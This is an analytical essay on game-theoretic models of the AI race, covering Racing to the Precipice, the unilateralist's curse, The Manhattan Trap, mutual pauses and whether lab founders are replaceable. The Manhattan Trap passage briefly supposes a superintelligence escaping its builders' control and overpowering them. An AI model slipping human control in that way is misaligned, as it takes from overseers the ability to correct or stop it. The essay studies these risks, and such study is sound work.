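In a version of the game with many rounds, AGI arrives at random and each country earns something from its AI in the meantime. If the slower pace earns more during that period, restraint is easier to sustain, especially when AGI seems far off. But labs that release better models sooner usually sell more, so interim earnings probably push them toward racing. A believer in imminent AGI should care less about those earnings than a sceptic does, so in that respect belief in AGI makes the profit motive less important.

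### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how hostility affects an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a level of ability, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

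A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Enmity, *e*, is 1 minus the value a team places on a rival's success. With an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Consider teams that know nobody's ability, including their own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning is worth more to it than losing by *e* times the safety level. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added risk for nothing. Balancing the gain against the loss gives a safety level of

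µ/(*en*)

or complete safety if this is 1 or more. More enmity and more teams both lower it.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with µ set to 1. At that value, a team with no ability that skips all precautions can match the most able team taking every precaution.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
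|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's ability** | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| **Only their own** | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| **Everyone's** | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every row. The reduction is larger for two teams than for five, except when teams know only their own ability, in which case it is 11 percentage points for both. Five teams are also riskier than two in every row, which is a problem because people keep founding new labs out of distrust of the existing ones. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot.

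The more surprising result is that the race is safest when no one knows anyone's ability. A leader that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut corners. When everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a lead of 0.25 gives 25 per cent safety at an enmity of 1 and 50 per cent at an enmity of 0.5. The AI race is unusually well informed, because frontier labs can compare their public models on a dozen benchmarks within days of release.

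Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared discoveries, joint projects and common aims. They leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, and don't ask where enmity comes from. In OpenAI's case, it came from arguments at parties, competition for staff and a rumour about a coffee shop.

### When distrust matters less

How much rival value matters depends on the terms of any agreement between the labs. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* models a race in which each side chooses whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, nobody wins, so a side gains by building alone only if the expected benefit of winning outweighs the expected harm of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable once the chance of doom is above 10 per cent.

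This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, because if both sides keep a promise not to build, neither can lose to the other. Under a slowdown, somebody still wins eventually, and it may be the rival. Labs that loathe each other might therefore find a complete ban easier to keep than a slowdown, though each would still worry that the other would cheat.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states that can either race to superintelligence or pause to make it safer. It puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent and allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and ability largely decides who wins. By the paper's formulas, a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A state would pause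 while its rival raced only if a catastrophe would be at least about 8.9 times as bad. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of winning, these thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

When the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the trailing state races, because cutting corners is the trailing state's best chance of catching up. A leading lab also gives up less by being cautious than a trailing lab does. So a delay by Anthropic, which was ahead in late 2026, is weaker evidence of special concern about safety than the same delay by a lab in fifth place would be.

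Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control has been growing since 2023, bringing each state closer to the point where a pause is in its interest. They cite open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes. But states give up little by signing a declaration, and the White House's 2025 plan for winning the race came after most of these events.

### The unilateralist's curse

Rival value and bonuses apply when people want different things. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains how a race can also start among people who all want the same thing. Suppose several people could each take some step alone, and each would take it only if they thought it was good for everyone. They all make honest mistakes in judging its value. If the step is harmful, it will still happen if just one of them wrongly thinks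 it is good, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

If each of *N* actors independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging that they should act, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose 20 people or companies could build AGI, and none of them is greedy, vain or frightened of a rival. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of judging that it should build AGI, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. If they all agreed to follow a majority vote, the chance that any of them would go ahead would be less than one in a million.

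This result depends heavily on the assumption that founders judge independently. But AI founders read the same books, go to the same conferences and hire each other's staff. If all 20 always reached the same conclusion, the chance would be 10 per cent, so the true figure is somewhere between that and the estimate for independent judgments. Founders' judgments also affect one another. OpenAI's founders decided to build partly because DeepMind already had, so the curse describes the first entrant better than later ones.

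Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone in this position should ask what it would mean if they were the only one in favour. In one of their examples, a person deciding alone should act whenever the step looks at all beneficial. With four people, each should wait until it looks better than zero by a full standard deviation of the error in their estimates. Applied to AI, a founder who notices that most informed people have declined to build something should take that as evidence against building it. (Founders are not famous for this.)

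The curse also works in reverse when an initiative, such as a pause, needs everyone's consent. If 20 developers must all agree and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the pause has an 88 per cent chance of failing.

One objection is that people who ignored the consensus have done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues accept this, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when his colleagues with access to them had not. The blog post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this objection its main argument. However, scientific mavericks can usually fail without causing a disaster for everyone else, and trial and error is a poor way to approach a step that might kill everyone. A harder problem for applying the curse to AI is that building it is a mistake only if it does more harm than good, and the founders dispute that it does.

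### Why a race to superintelligence may defeat itself

Governments are unlikely to race toward superintelligence unless they believe it would be enormously powerful. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this same belief is a reason not to race. It starts from two assumptions made by advocates of an American race, that superintelligence would let its first owner overwhelm any other military and that states understand this and want to survive.

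It follows that America's rivals would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centres before it was finished, even at some risk of nuclear war. The project would also seriously endanger its builders, because a system able to defeat every army could defeat theirs if they lost control of it. To give a decisive advantage, the system would have to improve too fast for others to catch up, which would leave very little time to learn how to control it. If everything went to plan, the few people in charge of it would hold the same power over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. This would endanger the liberal democracy that the project's advocates want to protect from China.

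Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, like the labs with a rival value of 0.5. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if neither races, 2 if only it races, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. Each should refrain from racing if it can verify that the other is refraining too. They think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would look quite different from ordinary commercial AI. This is doubtful now that frontier labs train their most powerful models for sale to the public.

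The argument works best against someone who holds all of the assumptions. A government that races for prestige or export sales can reject the starting point, because it doesn't need to believe in a decisive advantage. A government can also believe in the advantage but not in the danger, even though those views may be inconsistent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a more serious objection. A catastrophe that kills everyone is just as deadly to a state if its rival causes it. If the state expects its rival to race regardless, it faces much of the risk whatever it does, so that part of the risk doesn't affect its decision. This happens to a lesser degree in the two-lab model, where racing lowers the chance of safety by 30 percentage points if the rival is slow, but by only 10 if the rival is racing too. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the US thinks it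 has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it otherwise. The US considers those outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Rendall and colleagues likewise worry that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seemed intolerable.

So whether the race is self-defeating depends on whether restraint by one side changes what the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would. In the same example, an inspection agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 to 5 per cent would make it rational for the US to refrain.

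### What the models leave out

All these models take beliefs as given, so none can explain why Musk distrusted Page or why Hassabis wanted to win. They are also too flexible to test motives, because someone free to choose the rival value and the bonus can reproduce almost anything a lab does. The numbers are mostly guesses. Nobody knows whether going slow would make AI safe with probability 0.9, or whether racing would lower that probability to 0.6 or only to 0.89.

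Most of these models give two players a single, simultaneous choice between two speeds. Real labs choose again every few months and have many intermediate options, such as delaying one stage of training while other research continues. The race might also continue after the first superintelligence if a loser kept trying to build its own. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) lets risks accumulate over time and finds that this could create conditions for cooperation.

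Treating a lab or a country as one person hides the different views and interests within it. In 2017 Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever disagreed about money and control, so OpenAI had no single rival value. In countries, presidents have elections to win. People also don't reliably find the stable outcome. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that in a race lasting nine rounds on average, leading AI models adopt extreme strategies while people vary more. That difference could matter if governments start asking AI models for strategic advice.

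### Are the founders replaceable?

Beliefs can change the payoffs only if the people who hold them make a difference. The company Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* argues that they don't. It compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, and claims that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Its examples are Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who filed patents for the telephone on the same day, and civilisations that had never met but both invented intensive farming and monumental architecture. Mechanize has an interest in this argument because it builds AI to automate jobs. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose which technologies to develop first.

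The strongest case for replaceability rests on competition and incentives, and doesn't require a law of history. When OpenAI started, Google and Facebook were already competing for the same researchers. Once scaling laws were known and ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted the product, anyone with enough capital had a reason to build frontier models. In the 20-actor example, removing one actor lowers the chance that somebody builds from 88 per cent to 86.

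There is good evidence that founders matter to their own companies. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, by Becker and Hvide, examined the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs and found that sales of larger start-ups fell by about 60 per cent on average afterwards. An earlier version of the study, *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2015), found stronger effects in industries that spend more on research. But this doesn't show that founders matter to a whole industry, because customers of a failing company can go to its competitors. If Altman had never founded OpenAI, Google might have had many of its researchers and users.

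Founders are harder to replace when few people are trying. If only three groups in 2010 had been able and inclined to consider building AGI, each with the same 10 per cent chance of going ahead, removing one would have cut the chance that any would go ahead from 27 to 19 per cent. DeepMind's founders are therefore harder to dismiss as causes than xAI's. A substitute might also have behaved differently. Someone who trusted Google could have started a lab in 2015 without thinking of it as a race, and sold it a few years later.

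Even a replaceable founder can affect when AGI arrives. If the next person would have done the same thing two years later, the founder brought AGI forward by up to two years. Mechanize accepts that people can delay a technology, though it thinks they "only delay the inevitable". The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for little more than a delay.
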